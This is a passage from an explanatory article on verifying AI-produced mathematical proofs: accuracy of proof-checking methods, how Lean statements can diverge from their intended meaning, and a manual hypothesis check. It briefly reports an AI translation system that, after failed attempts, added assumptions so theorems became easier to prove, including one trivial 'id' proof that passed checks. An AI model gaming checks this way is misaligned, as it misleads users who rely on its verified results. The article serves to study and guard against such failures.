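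Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from First Proof's first batch, 11 valid and 10 flawed, and compared it with simpler ways of prompting a model. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
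| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level checking with ledger | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The ledger method judged the same number of proofs correctly as reading sentence by sentence. It caught one more flawed proof, Aletheia's, but wrongly rejected one more valid one. For someone who plans to build on a theorem, accepting a false proof is usually worse than rechecking a good one, so the trade may be worthwhile. But a difference of one proof in each category is very weak evidence that the ledger itself makes a difference.

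All three valid proofs that the ledger method rejected left out a condition that specialists take for granted. Two of them used a kernel matrix, a table of numbers whose diagonal entries are positive in practice but can be zero under the stated definition. The model flagged that dividing by such an entry might be impossible. A human expert would accept the omission, but a user who applied the result to a matrix with a zero on its diagonal would need the warning.

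First Proof's problems and solutions were also public by then. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the model had come across them, but could not rule out that the models had learned about them in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when told only to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects that earlier exposure helped it.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A proof that passes establishes that the formal statement is true without relying on citations, because any earlier theorem it uses must also have a Lean proof. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

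*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows this with three versions of the extreme value theorem, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements. One is correct. Another leaves out the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Lean would therefore never accept a complete proof of it, and repeated failures might alert the user.

The remaining version swaps the order of "there is an $x$" and "for every $y$". In the real theorem, there is a point $x$ such that $f(y) \leq f(x)$ for every $y$ in the set. In the altered version, for every $y$ there is an $x$ such that $f(y) \leq f(x)$. This is true of any function on any set, because one can choose $x = y$. Lean would accept a one-line proof, but the result would not show that a maximum exists. It holds even for $f(x) = x$ on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no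 maximum.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a system translated 227 statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations, but only 131 kept the intended meaning. One translation, about a group of matrices, left out the condition that the matrices have inverses. Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that lacks one. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every stated condition, even though it is not the kind of group the original statement was about.

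*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to translate 20 whole optimisation papers, including their proofs, into Lean. Lean accepted all the translations. Four experts, two to a paper, then compared the 494 translated statements with the originals and found that 21 did not match.

In one of these, the source remarks that the path of a certain system converges in a strong sense if a condition called the Kadec–Klee property holds. The Lean version assumes the Kadec–Klee property and concludes the same property, without mentioning the path. Its proof is the single word `id`, which returns the assumption. The automatic check for meaning also approved it.

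Repeated attempts to finish a proof can make such errors more likely, because an extra assumption makes a theorem easier to prove. Bai and colleagues let their system add assumptions only after several failed attempts, and only if it identified something missing. Sometimes this restored a condition the paper stated elsewhere, which is harmless. In other cases, the system assumed a fact it should have proved.

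Other projects compare the two versions piece by piece. *Fyan* (2026) pairs each condition in the source with one in the Lean statement. If the source assumes both $x > 0$ and $x < 1$ but the Lean version has only $x > 0$, then $x < 1$ has no match and is shown as an omission. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses Lean to check individual steps of an ordinary proof, and has a model score how well each formal step matches the original. A step that proves the converse, or assumes what it should prove, fails regardless of its other scores.

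A famous open problem is easier to check in this respect, because mathematicians have already agreed on its exact wording. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to compare only the final statement and its definitions with the standard version, not the millions of lines of proof. Even so, *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites a 2025 report that the Lean versions of several well-known Erdős problems omitted assumptions or changed the question. Specialised results are harder to check because their definitions may not yet exist in Lean. Bai and colleagues first had to build a library of background results, and their system then used an average of about 111 million tokens per paper.

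A Lean proof also leaves open who first proved the result, so a user still has to search the literature to give credit.

### Checking a theorem before using it

Anyone who gets a theorem from a model can do most of these checks by hand. The first step is to open the source and copy the theorem word for word, together with any definitions or standing assumptions from earlier in the paper. A paraphrase is not enough, because it may leave out a condition that the proof fails to meet.

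The next step is to match each hypothesis with something the proof has established. For the example of $f(x) = x$ on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the comparison looks like this:

| Hypothesis of the theorem | What the proof has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The set is nonempty | It contains 1/2 | Yes |
| The set is compact | It leaves out its limits, 0 and 1 | No |
| The function is continuous | $f(x) = x$ is continuous | Yes |

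A single "no" rules out the citation. The proof might still work after a change, such as adding 0 and 1 to the set, if the rest of the argument allows it. The theorem's conclusion needs checking as carefully as its hypotheses, because a theorem that applies may still be too weak, as in the clique-counting example.

If no source passes these checks, the model should leave the gap open and describe it, instead of citing the closest match. For the Steinberg gap, it could write that the proof needs a gluing theorem for matrices with five or more rows over a regular ring containing a field, and list the searches that failed to find one. A colleague who knows Tulenbaev's paper could then supply the reference.
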